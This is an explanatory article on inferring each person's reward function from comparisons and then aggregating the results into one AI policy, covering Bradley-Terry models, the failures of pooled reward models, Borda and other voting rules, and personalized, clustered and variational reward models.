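# Inferring individual reward functions from human feedback before aggregating them into collective AI policies

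## What it means to infer individual rewards and then combine them

Many AI systems, such as a chatbot, a town's information service or a program that sends donated food to charities, serve a large number of people who want different things, but the developers must settle on one way for the system to act. One approach is to first estimate, separately for each person, how good that person finds each possible outcome. The developers then combine the estimates into a single objective and train the system to pursue it. The estimates are based on feedback, which can be choices between two options, recordings of people doing a task themselves, or other observed behaviour.

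### Rewards, policies and decision processes

A town might run one assistant for all its residents, who ask it about bus times, planning permission or the new traffic scheme. Residents disagree about what a good answer is. Some want two lines and a link, others want the reasons behind a rule, and on the traffic scheme they may want it to say quite different things.

A *reward function* represents one resident's view by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that are better for that person. If Ana's reward function gives 2 to a short answer and 1 to a long one, the short answer is better for her. A *policy* is a rule for what the assistant does in each situation, and it can include random choices. For example, a policy might answer bus questions briefly nine times out of ten and at length the rest of the time.

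The usual mathematical frame for both is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of states (the conversation so far), actions (the assistant's possible replies), transitions (the probability of each next state after an action, which here depends on how the resident is likely to write back) and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Reinforcement learning methods search for a policy with high expected total reward, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Work on language models tends to simplify the frame. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that many methods treat each question as independent of the others, which removes the transitions. The aim is then a high average reward over the questions people typically ask.

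*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) models a group of people as a single decision process with N reward functions, one per person, instead of one. Everyone shares the same states, actions and transitions. But a policy can be the best one for Ana and a poor one for her neighbour, so "the best policy" has no meaning until somebody decides how to weigh the N people's rewards against each other.

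### From comparisons to a trained policy

Few people could write down their own reward function. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common way of training chatbots to behave as people want, doesn't require them to. Developers start with a language model already trained on large amounts of text and on sample answers, then show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They do this because, according to Liu and colleagues, comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.

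The developers fit a *reward model*, which estimates a reward function, to these comparisons. It is often a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Reinforcement learning then shifts the assistant's policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly. The training objective also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting model, because a policy optimized too strongly for the score ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

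Fitting the reward model requires a *choice model*, an assumption about how a person's rewards produce the answers they give. The most widely used is the *Bradley-Terry model*, from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Ana's rewards of 2 and 1 differ by 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the formula gives 1/1.37, so she picks the short answer about 73% of the time. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The log-odds of preferring one option over the other equal the difference in their rewards. Estimation uses the formula in reverse to find the rewards that make the observed answers most probable. If Ana chose the short answer in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best estimate of the difference would be the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1.

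The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to every number in Ana's reward function leaves her predicted answers unchanged, so no number of comparisons can reveal the level of her rewards. Statisticians say the level is not *identifiable*. This is harmless while Ana is the only user, but it starts to matter once her rewards have to be combined with other people's in a single objective.

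### One pooled model, or one model per person

In ordinary RLHF, developers fit one *pooled reward model* to everyone's comparisons. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that this treats the people answering as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared standard. Pooling has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. Where they disagree, the model still gives each answer a single score, which resolves the disagreement in a way nobody explicitly chose.

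*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of how pooling feedback can hide disagreement. Half the population gives three options A, B and C the rewards 1, 1/2 and 0. The other half gives them 0, 1/2 and 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first half prefers A to B 62% of the time and the second half 38% of the time, so the pooled rate is 50%. The pooled rate is also 50% for every other pair, as if everyone were indifferent between the three options. Training may then settle on A or C by accident, which leaves half the population with a reward of 0. If the developers keep track of who gave each answer, they can estimate two reward functions, see that B gives everyone 1/2, and choose it as the compromise.

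That last step needs a rule that favours compromises, though. All three options have an average reward of 1/2, so a developer who averages the rewards would gain nothing here from inferring each person's rewards separately.

The *two-stage method* keeps individual preferences apart until an explicit rule combines them. In full it runs as follows.

1. Collect answers and record who gave each one. The "person" may also be a group, such as the town's shopkeepers, with several members answering for it.
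2. Choose a choice model. For comparisons this is usually Bradley-Terry. Recorded behaviour needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want.
3. Estimate each person's reward function. One person rarely gives many answers, so methods often borrow strength across people. Both Park and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues assume that everyone weighs the same few underlying features, each in their own way. All the data then help to find the features, and a person's own answers only have to fix the weights.
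4. Put the estimates on a common scale. Zhong and colleagues add the same fixed constant to everybody's rewards. The constant cancels out of every comparison, yet they note that a different constant can lead to a different final policy.
5. Combine the estimates into one objective. Candidates include the average reward, the reward of the worst-off person, and the product of everyone's rewards (the Nash rule). Park and colleagues use a family of rules with one adjustable parameter, which runs from the minimum through the average to the maximum.
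6. Optimise a policy for that objective. The result is the *collective policy*, one policy for the whole group.
7. Test the policy. Checking the reward models alone is not enough, since, as Halpern and colleagues stress, a reward model with desirable properties need not produce a policy that has them. The ideal measure is the *welfare loss*: how much worse the chosen policy is than the best one, judged by people's true rewards and the chosen rule. Outside simulations nobody knows the true rewards, so developers have to fall back on answers that they kept out of the fitting.

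Zhong and colleagues distinguish the statistical part of this work from the part that is a value judgement. More data will improve step 3, but it can only partly settle step 4 and cannot settle step 5.

### Aggregation rules and the Borda count

An *aggregation rule* turns many people's rewards or rankings into one objective, ranking or policy. Some rules, such as taking the average or the minimum, use the reward values themselves. Voting rules need only each person's ranking of the options. The *Borda count*, a voting rule that comes up often in this field, gives an option one point from each person for every option that person ranks below it. With three options, a person's first choice gets 2 points, their second gets 1 and their last gets 0.

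Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Option A has 8 first places and 4 second places, which makes 20 points. B has 9 and 6, for 24 points, and C has 6 and 13, for 25. The Borda order is therefore C, B, A, although C has the fewest first places. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, eliminates C, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third method, ranked pairs, uses head-to-head majorities. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the method discards the narrowest victory, A's over B, and B wins. The same ballots produce three different winners, so the choice of rule in step 5 can matter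 as much as the accuracy of the estimates that go into it.

Estimating individual rewards before applying a voting rule is useful because people can't rank everything an assistant might say. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast this setting with an election, which has a short, fixed list of candidates and where theorists often assume that every voter ranks all of them. An assistant could give endlessly many answers to endlessly many questions, and each person sees a tiny sample. A reward function can score answers that its owner has never seen, so it can supply the missing rankings. WeBuildAI, a 2019 system for distributing food donations, worked this way. According to *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024), its developers learned a separate reward function for each of 18 stakeholders from eight features, such as travel time and local poverty rates.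 Each stakeholder's model then ranked the possible recipients, and the Borda count merged the rankings, as *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes. Under idealised conditions, a pooled Bradley-Terry model also ranks answers by their Borda scores, even if nobody chose that rule.

### Where the idea comes from

Economists have long estimated people's preferences from their choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts this with engineers' habit of taking the objective as given. In machine learning, Stuart Russell posed the problem of *inverse reinforcement learning* (working out a reward function from behaviour) in 1998, according to an introductory LessWrong entry, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* supplied early methods in 2000. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004)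 showed that a system can perform nearly as well as an expert without recovering the expert's true rewards. This is enough to copy one person, but the rewards themselves are needed to combine those of several people.

The other half of the idea, combining rewards, draws on social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field from Condorcet and Borda in the 18th century to Kenneth Arrow and others in the 20th. Researchers brought the two halves together in the late 2010s. An earlier position paper had suggested that models of people's moral values might vote on their behalf. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built such a system for dilemmas facing self-driving cars, using 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people. *Multi-Principal Assistance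 Games* (2020) applied a similar combination to robots that learn from several people's behaviour.

### Where error enters

Having too few answers from each person is the most common source of error. Even Noothigattu and colleagues' enormous dataset has only about 14 comparisons per person. Suppose Ana's true rewards for two answers differ by 1. If she compares them ten times, there is still about a one-in-ten chance that she picks each equally often or picks the worse one more often. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) reports that when answers were sparse in simulated robot tasks, grouping users with similar preferences led to higher social welfare than modelling each user separately.

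More answers do not help if the choice model is wrong, which is called *misspecification*. Dai and Fleisig mention people's tendency to favour long or flattering text. If residents pick the longer text because it looks thorough, but would be happier with the shorter one, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices will assign the longer text a higher reward, and more data will make this wrong estimate more certain.

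Because the scale of each person's rewards is unknown, combining them can be unreliable even when each estimate predicts that person's choices well. Suppose two residents give option A a reward of 1 and option B a reward of 0, while a third gives A 0 and B 1. A has the higher average, 2/3 to 1/3. If the third resident's numbers are multiplied by three, B has the higher average, 1 to 2/3, although nobody's preferred option has changed. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) identifies this sensitivity to scale as a shortcoming of methods that maximise a welfare function of the reward numbers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a person's estimated rewards reflects how consistently they answer, which may not match how much they care.

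People may also answer dishonestly once they know how their answers will count. Park and colleagues give an example in which everyone states, in percentages, how strongly they favour each of two options. The rule takes the lowest figure given for each option and rescales the two figures to add up to 100. Everyone but one person says 20 and 80. The last person's true view is 60 and 40, and reporting it honestly gives a result of 33 and 67. If that person instead claims 87 and 13, the result becomes 60 and 40, which matches their true view. This works no matter how many other people take part.

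## When a single pooled reward model is not enough

Before estimating anyone's rewards, developers have to decide whether to model people separately. Pooling everyone's comparisons is simpler and uses fewer resources, but it can fail when people want different things and some care much more than others.

### What a pooled model computes

Suppose 60% of a town's residents prefer answer A to answer B by 2 reward units, and the other 40% prefer B by 5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone in the larger group picks A with probability 0.881, and someone in the smaller group with probability 0.007. The share of all comparisons that A wins is

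0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.007 = 0.531

A pooled model therefore gives A a higher reward than B, by about 0.125. But the residents' own rewards favour B by an average of 0.8 (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8).

The problem arises because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens out towards 0 and 1. Someone who prefers B by 5 already picks it 99.3% of the time. If the whole minority preferred B by 50 instead, A's share would fall only from 53.1% to 52.8%, so A stays ahead however strongly they feel. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes the same effect for rewards that are weighted sums of features. If the feature differences between options follow a normal distribution, the pooled model's weights are proportional to an average of people's weights, with each person counted according to the variance of their answers. The people with the firmest preferences count least because their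 answers vary least. On the A-or-B question, the variance is about sixteen times smaller for the minority than for the majority.

With more than two options, the pooled model ranks them by Borda count. Fitting adjusts each option's reward until its predicted win rate, averaged over the options it is compared with, matches the observed one. A higher reward means a higher predicted win rate against every opponent, so the fitted rewards have the same order as the observed average win rates. An option's average win rate is the probability that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative, which is another form of its Borda count. The result assumes unlimited data and a model that can give every option its own reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo in 1929.

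Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to hidden context, their term for anything that influences the answers but isn't an input to the reward model. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. A pooled model learns to leave the grant out, which is slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need it.

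Hidden context can also be the instructions that raters received. The same researchers used a public dataset in which half of the comparisons judged helpfulness and half judged harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher for 3.7% of these prompts, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both kinds.

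A pooled ranking also depends on which options the developers happen to include. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with two equally large groups:

| Answer | Group 1's reward | Group 2's reward | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Y | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If people compare only X and Y, the pooled model ranks Y first, in line with the average. Adding Z, which is nobody's favourite, puts X first. Both groups prefer X to Z, but group 1 mildly prefers Z to Y, so X beats Z more often than Y does. Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using rewards they estimated from the answers. Changing how often each option appears in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

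The average reward isn't obviously the right target. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count tends to favour options that most people find acceptable, which some will like and others will find bland. A ranking that changes with the choice of comparisons is harder to defend.

### Why anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average

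If the comparisons are anonymous, no method can recover the average reward from the same data. Suppose every resident of another town prefers A by 0.125. Each would pick A 53.1% of the time, so A would win the same share of comparisons as in the 60/40 town. But the average reward favours A by 0.125 in this town and B by 0.8 in the 60/40 town. Any method that infers the average from that share will therefore be wrong about at least one of the towns, and collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate of the share more precise.

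Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a version of this for people who always pick the option they prefer, and Shirali and colleagues extended it to any continuous choice model. The theorems assume that nobody recorded who gave which answer and that people's rewards may differ in any way. One of the proofs relies on diluting the population. If we multiply everyone's rewards by 100 in any population, and then add enough completely indifferent people that the original ones make up only 1%, the average rewards stay the same but 99% of the answers are now random. However many answers a developer plans to collect, a stronger dilution can make the signal too weak to detect.

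The argument depends on the choice model being nonlinear. Halpern and colleagues note that one could recover the average if the probability of choosing A rose linearly with the difference in rewards.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how much average reward pooling can lose in the worst case, and Halpern and colleagues set out the theorems. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a number η measures how strongly people's answers depend on them. When η is large and training has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy's average reward can be about η times that of the pooled policy, or more. Any method that sees only one anonymous comparison per person can lose a factor of about η/2. Nash learning from human feedback keeps the worst-case loss to about that factor. It skips the reward model and looks for a policy whose answers people prefer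 at least half the time to those of any rival policy. These figures are worst cases rather than forecasts. Even Nash learning would choose A in the 60/40 town, because it works from the same 53.1%.

### What linked answers add

We can learn more if we record which answers came from the same person. Suppose each resident answers the A-or-B question twice. In the 60/40 town, 87% give the same answer both times. In the town where everyone prefers A by 0.125, only 50% do, so we can distinguish these two towns.

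It still doesn't determine the average preference. If half of a town preferred A by about 3.2 and the other half preferred B by about 2.2, A would again win 53.1% of comparisons and 87% of residents would repeat their answer, but this time the average would favour A by 0.5.

Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict pairs of answers from the same person, possibly to different questions, and use it to estimate how much reward differences vary from person to person. They then add an approximate correction for that variation to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In a small simulation with three types of user, the corrected policy moved towards the policy with the highest average reward. Halpern and colleagues report stronger theoretical results for rewards that are weighted sums of shared features. Under some further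 conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the full mix of preferences in the population, and therefore to calculate any welfare objective.

Shirali and colleagues describe an exact method that requires richer data. It uses panels with one member from each type of user and keeps only the comparisons on which the whole panel agrees. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of unanimity for one option over the other depend on the sum of the members' reward differences. A panel of five that mirrors the 60/40 town has three members who prefer A by 2 and two who prefer B by 5. The sum favours B by 4, so unanimity for B is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as unanimity for A. The method correctly favours B, but only about one panel in 590 would be unanimous.

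They also proved that, with more than three types, any loss function that trains a policy directly and reliably finds the best policy must discard the disagreements. Fitting a separate reward model for each type and averaging the results avoids this but requires extra training and memory. In their test on the language model Llama-3-8B, with simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length text, better data brought a modest gain. The pooled reward model ordered 89.6% of test pairs as the true average did, compared with 93.9% for a model trained on unanimous panels.

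### When pooling overrides a unanimous preference

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, checked pooled fitting against two axioms from social choice theory. *Pareto optimality* requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the collective ranking is that one. Bradley-Terry fitting can violate both, as can a broad family of similar methods.

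In their linear setting, each option has fixed, known feature values, and each person's reward is a weighted sum of those values. The pooled model must also be a weighted sum of them. Everyone supplies a complete ranking of the options, so the failures don't come from a lack of data.

The counterexample has three options with two features each, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), plus a near-copy of each. A majority ranks a above b above c, and everyone else ranks them in reverse. The copy of c has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second. Everyone prefers this copy to c, the majority because they care mostly about the second feature and the minority because they dislike the first. But the Bradley-Terry fit best matches the comparisons between more distinct options by spacing a, b and c evenly, which requires a positive weight on the first feature and almost no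 weight on the second. The pooled model therefore ranks c above its copy, even though everyone prefers the copy. It also violates the majority axiom, because most people share the same ranking and the fit produces a different one.

Averaging correct individual rewards can't lead to the first mistake, because if the copy has a higher reward for every person, it also has a higher average. A pooled model with a free reward for each option avoids the mistake too, because it follows the Borda count, which respects unanimity. The mistake comes from combining pooling with a restricted formula, which real reward models need to score answers that nobody has compared. Halpern and colleagues say that later work found the same mistake in richer classes of model. They add that perfect unanimity is unlikely in practice, but that the axiom matters as a minimum standard.

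Ge and colleagues offer a rule that satisfies both axioms. It scores each option by how many others it beats by majority vote, then fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the highest-scoring option that a linear reward function could put there without reversing a unanimous preference. The rule requires the majority's choice on every pair of options. They suggest that reward functions fitted to each person separately could supply any missing choices, as in the two-stage method.

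### The case for pooling

Pooling needs no record of who answered what, so there are no personal profiles to store or leak. It also uses every answer to fit one reward model. Aouad and colleagues compared pooling with a method that sorts people into groups and fits a model to each. The grouping method did better than pooling with two groups, but its results worsened with three or five, possibly because each group had too little data.

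A pooled model also ranks options correctly when disagreement is mostly noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that it ranks options by their average reward if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, under a mild condition on that distribution. The Pell Grant example violates this assumption because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about other content.

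People can disagree often while wanting the same thing. Liu and colleagues describe a common model in which everyone shares one reward function but some people answer more reliably than others. Each person has a number β that multiplies the reward differences in the Bradley-Terry formula. If two options differ in reward by 1, a careful rater with a β of 2 picks the better one 88% of the time, and a careless rater with a β of 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. They disagree 46% of the time, but both pick the better option more often than not, so pooling their answers still puts it first and separate reward models would gain little.

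### The sign estimator

The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues partly corrects the fault in pooling, and it requires neither separate reward models nor linked answers. Ordinary fitting penalizes a reward model according to how improbable it makes each answer. The sign estimator only counts how many answers the model predicts wrongly, which pulls the model towards the majority's choice on each pair. Minimizing that count exactly is computationally hard, so the researchers replace it with a smooth curve.

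The method assumes that people's deviations from the average reward are symmetric, so that a deviation in one direction is as common as an equal deviation in the other. For any pair of options, the majority then prefers the one with the higher average reward. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the method recovers the order of the options by average reward. If rewards are weighted sums of features, it recovers the direction of the average weights (their sizes relative to each other) but not their overall scale. It doesn't recover each person's rewards, so it can't support a rule that protects the worst-off person.

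The sign estimator also doesn't fix the 60/40 example. A wins 53.1% of the comparisons, so the estimator ranks A first, just as ordinary pooling does. The residents' differences are not symmetric around the average, since 60% of residents sit 2.8 units to one side of it and 40% sit 4.2 units to the other. The sign estimator improves on ordinary pooling when one set of weights has to fit many pairs at once.

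Aouad and colleagues tested this on 200 simulated people. They gave a language model summaries of real people's survey answers and asked how likely each person was to prefer one chatbot answer to another, for 43,834 pairs. Compared with ordinary pooling, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the estimated and true average weights from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from roughly 13% to under 8%. The data didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method seems to tolerate some departure from it. But the simulated people differed by only about 10 percentage points on a typical pair. Real residents arguing over a traffic scheme may disagree much more, and their preferences may be less symmetric.

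### How to tell whether disagreement is real

A practical way to tell random answers from different rewards is to ask some people the same question twice, far enough apart that they have forgotten their first answer. People who answer at random contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, while people with different rewards mostly repeat their own answers and contradict their neighbours. In the 60/40 town, residents agree with themselves 87% of the time and with a random neighbour only 50%. Differences in reliability can also cause a gap between these two figures, so it helps to check that some people on each side of the question answer consistently.

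Developers who already have several answers from each person can hold some back and test whether knowing who answered helps predict them. If a model with separate or grouped rewards predicts the held-back answers no better than a pooled one, either the disagreement is mostly noise or there is too little data to learn from it.

Anonymous data give weaker clues. Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a distribution of possible rewards for each option instead of a single number, then calculate what share of the variation in rewards the visible features explain. In one version of the method, that share was 0.89 for helpfulness comparisons and 0.77 for harmlessness comparisons, but 0.53 for the two combined. A low share shows that the model is missing something, but not whether that is the person, the instructions or inconsistency.

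Another test uses three options. If one Bradley-Terry model describes everybody, the product of the shares preferring A to B, B to C and C to A equals the product of the three opposite shares. A mixture of groups usually breaks this equality, but often by very little. Shirali and colleagues give an example of two equal groups with rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 4, for which the products are 0.048 and 0.049. If two equal groups have exactly opposite rewards, every share is 50% and the test can't detect the disagreement.

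## Estimating each person's reward from comparisons

If such tests show that residents really want different things, the developers need a reward model for each of them. Ten or twenty answers are too few to train a whole reward model, so most methods estimate a few numbers for each person and learn everything else from other people's answers.

### One person alone

The simplest reward model describes each option by a list of features and gives the person a weight for each one:

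r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x)

Here φ₁(x) might be the number of reasons that answer x gives for a rule, and w₁ how much Ana values each reason. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that Ana picks one answer over another depends on the differences between the answers' features, each multiplied by her weight for that feature.

*Maximum likelihood* estimation finds the weights that make her recorded choices most probable. A computer starts from a guess and improves it in small steps. At each step, every recorded choice shifts the weights towards the features of the option she picked, in proportion to the probability that the current weights gave to the option she rejected. A surprising choice therefore shifts the weights much more than one they already predict. The best estimate is the set of weights at which the shifts from all her choices cancel out.

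Suppose Ana compares 20 pairs of answers that are alike except that one gives an extra reason, and she picks the answer with the extra reason 15 times. The estimated weight is the log-odds, ln(15/5) = ln 3 = 1.10. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(1/15 + 1/5) = 0.52. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 2.11, so her true rate of picking the answer with the extra reason could be anywhere from 52% to 89%. The developers can be fairly sure that she likes reasons but have little idea how much. Halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons, so if she picked the answer with the extra reason 75 times in 100, the estimate would still be 1.10 but the standard error would fall to 0.23.

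Estimates get much worse when there are many features. Developers often use a language model's internal representation of a text as the features, which can be 4,096 numbers or more. Twenty answers cannot determine 4,096 weights, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit them perfectly.

Even with one feature, there may be no finite best estimate. If Ana picked the fuller answer in all 20 comparisons, a larger weight would always make her choices more probable. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) avoids this by adding a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which guarantees a single finite estimate. With λ = 0.5, the value in the paper's simulations, Ana's weight would be 2.13.

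The penalty also pulls every other estimate towards indifference, most strongly for people who have answered few comparisons. With the same λ, three people who each pick the fuller answer 75% of the time get weights of 0.51 after 4 comparisons, 0.88 after 20 and 1.04 after 100. If the developers later average the rewards, people who answered fewer comparisons will have less influence on the result.

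In Freedman's simulation, each person's reward was a weighted sum of six known features, though real developers rarely know the right features. The rewards fitted from 20 comparisons per person ordered between 86% and 91% of new pairs correctly.

### Shared features with personal weights

Residents' tastes may differ along only a few lines, such as length, tone and how much an answer explains. Park and colleagues build this assumption into an algorithm. It starts from a pretrained model that represents each text as d numbers. A shared function ψ compresses these into k new features, with k much smaller than d, and each person i has a personal vector θᵢ of k weights:

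rᵢ(x) = θᵢ · ψ(φ(x))

1. Take everyone's comparisons, labelled by person, and find ψ and all the personal vectors together by maximum likelihood.
2. Collect all the reward functions that give nearly the same reward differences as the best estimate on the recorded pairs.
3. For each person, choose the policy with the best worst-case reward over that collection, measured against a reference policy.

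Someone who joins later needs only a short version. The developers keep ψ fixed and fit k new weights to that person's answers.

Sharing ψ across people leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. Fitting N people separately requires N × d weights. If ψ is linear, sharing it requires d × k numbers for ψ and N × k for the personal vectors. With 10,000 people, 4,096 original features and 8 shared ones, the total falls from about 41 million to 112,768. If each person answers 20 questions, the developers have 200,000 answers, which is far too few to estimate 41 million unknowns but workable for 112,768.

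Adding participants reduces only part of the error. In Park and colleagues' error bound, the error in the shared features shrinks as the total number of answers grows, but the error in Ana's weights depends on the number of her own answers. They also prove that in the worst case, the resulting loss to a person cannot fall faster than √(k/m), where m is the number of that person's answers. Halving this part of the error therefore takes four times as many answers from Ana, however many neighbours join in.

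The method assumes that the original participants are diverse enough for their personal vectors to spread over all k directions. Suppose one resident uses a screen reader and dislikes tables, but none of the original participants cared about tables. Nothing in the participants' answers would lead the shared features to include tables, so the resident's k weights could not express the dislike. More answers from the resident would only give a more precise estimate of the closest reward function those features can express, which would still leave out the dislike.

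A well-known version of the method is low-rank reward modeling (LoRe). Its shared features are a few basic reward functions, built as extra outputs of one network. LoRe requires each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to one, so each person's reward function is a weighted average of the basic ones. If one basic function favours detail and none favours brevity, a resident who hates detail can give the first function zero weight but not negative weight. Freedman drops this restriction so that people can put negative weight on things that others like. Freedman also cites evidence that as few as ten comparisons can be enough to fit a new person's weights once the basic functions exist.

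A reward model needs a default for people who have given no answers. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Lipton and Leqi, 2024) trains a vector for each known user jointly with the reward model and uses one generic vector for everyone else.

### Clusters of similar people

Developers can go further and assume that people fall into a few groups, or *clusters*, whose members share a reward function. Park and colleagues' clustering algorithm fits K reward functions and assigns each person to the one that makes their answers most probable. In practice, it alternates between assigning people to clusters and refitting each cluster's reward function to its members' answers.

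Choosing the number of clusters means trading bias against variance. Adding clusters makes the members of each more alike, so its reward function fits them more closely (less bias), but each function then rests on fewer answers and varies more by chance (more variance). Park and colleagues' error bound contains a term for each effect, and adding clusters shrinks the first and increases the second. Aouad and colleagues' experiment, where two groups worked better than three or five, is consistent with this tradeoff.

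Clustering requires very few answers from a new person. Suppose members of one cluster pick the fuller answer 75% of the time and members of the other pick it 25% of the time. The odds that Ana belongs to the first cluster triple each time she picks the fuller answer and fall to a third of their value each time she picks the shorter one. If she starts at even odds and picks the fuller answer in four of five comparisons, the odds become 27 to 1. Estimating her own weight from the same five answers would give 1.39 with a standard error of 1.12, which is too imprecise to be of much use.

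Clustering limits Ana to one of K reward functions. Someone unlike everybody else gets the reward function of the cluster that fits best, however poorly, and answering more questions cannot change that unless the developers add clusters. A method called PAL loosens this restriction by giving each person a blend of several prototypes.

There is little evidence from real people. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) split 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts into two clusters. The two cluster models predicted 53.2% and 52.7% of their members' held-out choices, while a pooled model predicted 52.1% of the whole group's. All three figures are close to chance, and the differences are too small to show that clustering helped.

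### A distribution over personal vectors

A single estimate for each person looks equally certain whether it rests on three answers or three hundred. *Variational* methods instead estimate a probability distribution over each person's vector. They assume that these vectors share a common distribution across the population, and they train a network called an encoder to take a person's past comparisons and output the mean and variance of that person's vector. Developers can then run the encoder on whatever answers a new person has given, without any further fitting.

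Variational preference learning (VPL) brought this approach to reward models. With few answers per person, however, the encoder can give everybody nearly the same distribution, and the model then behaves like a pooled one. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this with variational reward factorization (VRF), which combines the encoder with shared basic reward functions.

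1. The encoder turns each of the person's comparisons into a separate guess about their vector, with a mean and a variance.
2. The method averages the guesses, giving each a weight of one over its variance. If one comparison suggests a value of 1 with variance 1 and another suggests 3 with variance 4, the combined value is 1.4 with variance 0.8. The variance shrinks as answers accumulate.
3. Each basic reward function also has a mean and a variance in the same space. The person's weight on it is larger the closer the two distributions are, and the weights add up to one.
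4. When the basic functions disagree about a pair of options, the method moves its prediction closer to 50%.

To see the effect of the last step, suppose Ana's weights are split equally between two basic functions. One scores answer A 3 points higher than answer B, and the other scores it 1 point lower. The average difference is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance that she picks A. Lee and colleagues divide this average by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of the two differences, here 4. This gives 0.62 and lowers the predicted chance to 65%.

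Their method brought predicted probabilities closer to actual frequencies on PRISM, a dataset of real conversations. The average gap fell from 8.4 percentage points with a pooled model to 2.7. On Reddit summaries, the gap narrowed from 13.5 to 7.6 points in one setting but widened slightly in another, where each person had given more answers. Lee and colleagues also tested methods on new PRISM users with one to nine past comparisons. VRF was the most accurate at every number of comparisons, and its lead over the next best method was largest, at 1.9 points, with just one comparison.

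A person unlike everybody else may get a wide distribution, which is a useful warning that the estimate is uncertain. But the encoder has learned to interpret only answers like those in its training data, and the final reward is a blend of existing basic functions, so the resident who dislikes tables could instead get a narrow distribution around the wrong vector.

### A starting point that adapts quickly

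*Meta-learning* relies on people being similar enough that one set of starting weights can suit everybody after a small adjustment. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies it to personal reward models that are weighted sums of two basic reward functions. Training splits each person's answers into a small part for adjusting the weights and a large part for checking the result. An inner loop moves the starting weights one step towards fitting the small part. An outer loop then changes the starting weights and the basic functions so that the adjusted model predicts the large part better. Training therefore favours starting weights that work well after the adjustment, even if they aren't the best fit for anyone before it.

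The inner loop runs once for each new person. After a few answers, their reward model has moved only a little from the common starting point, which is sensible when the answers are mostly noise. This approach keeps the weights near values that suit people in general, whereas the ordinary penalty pulls them towards indifference.

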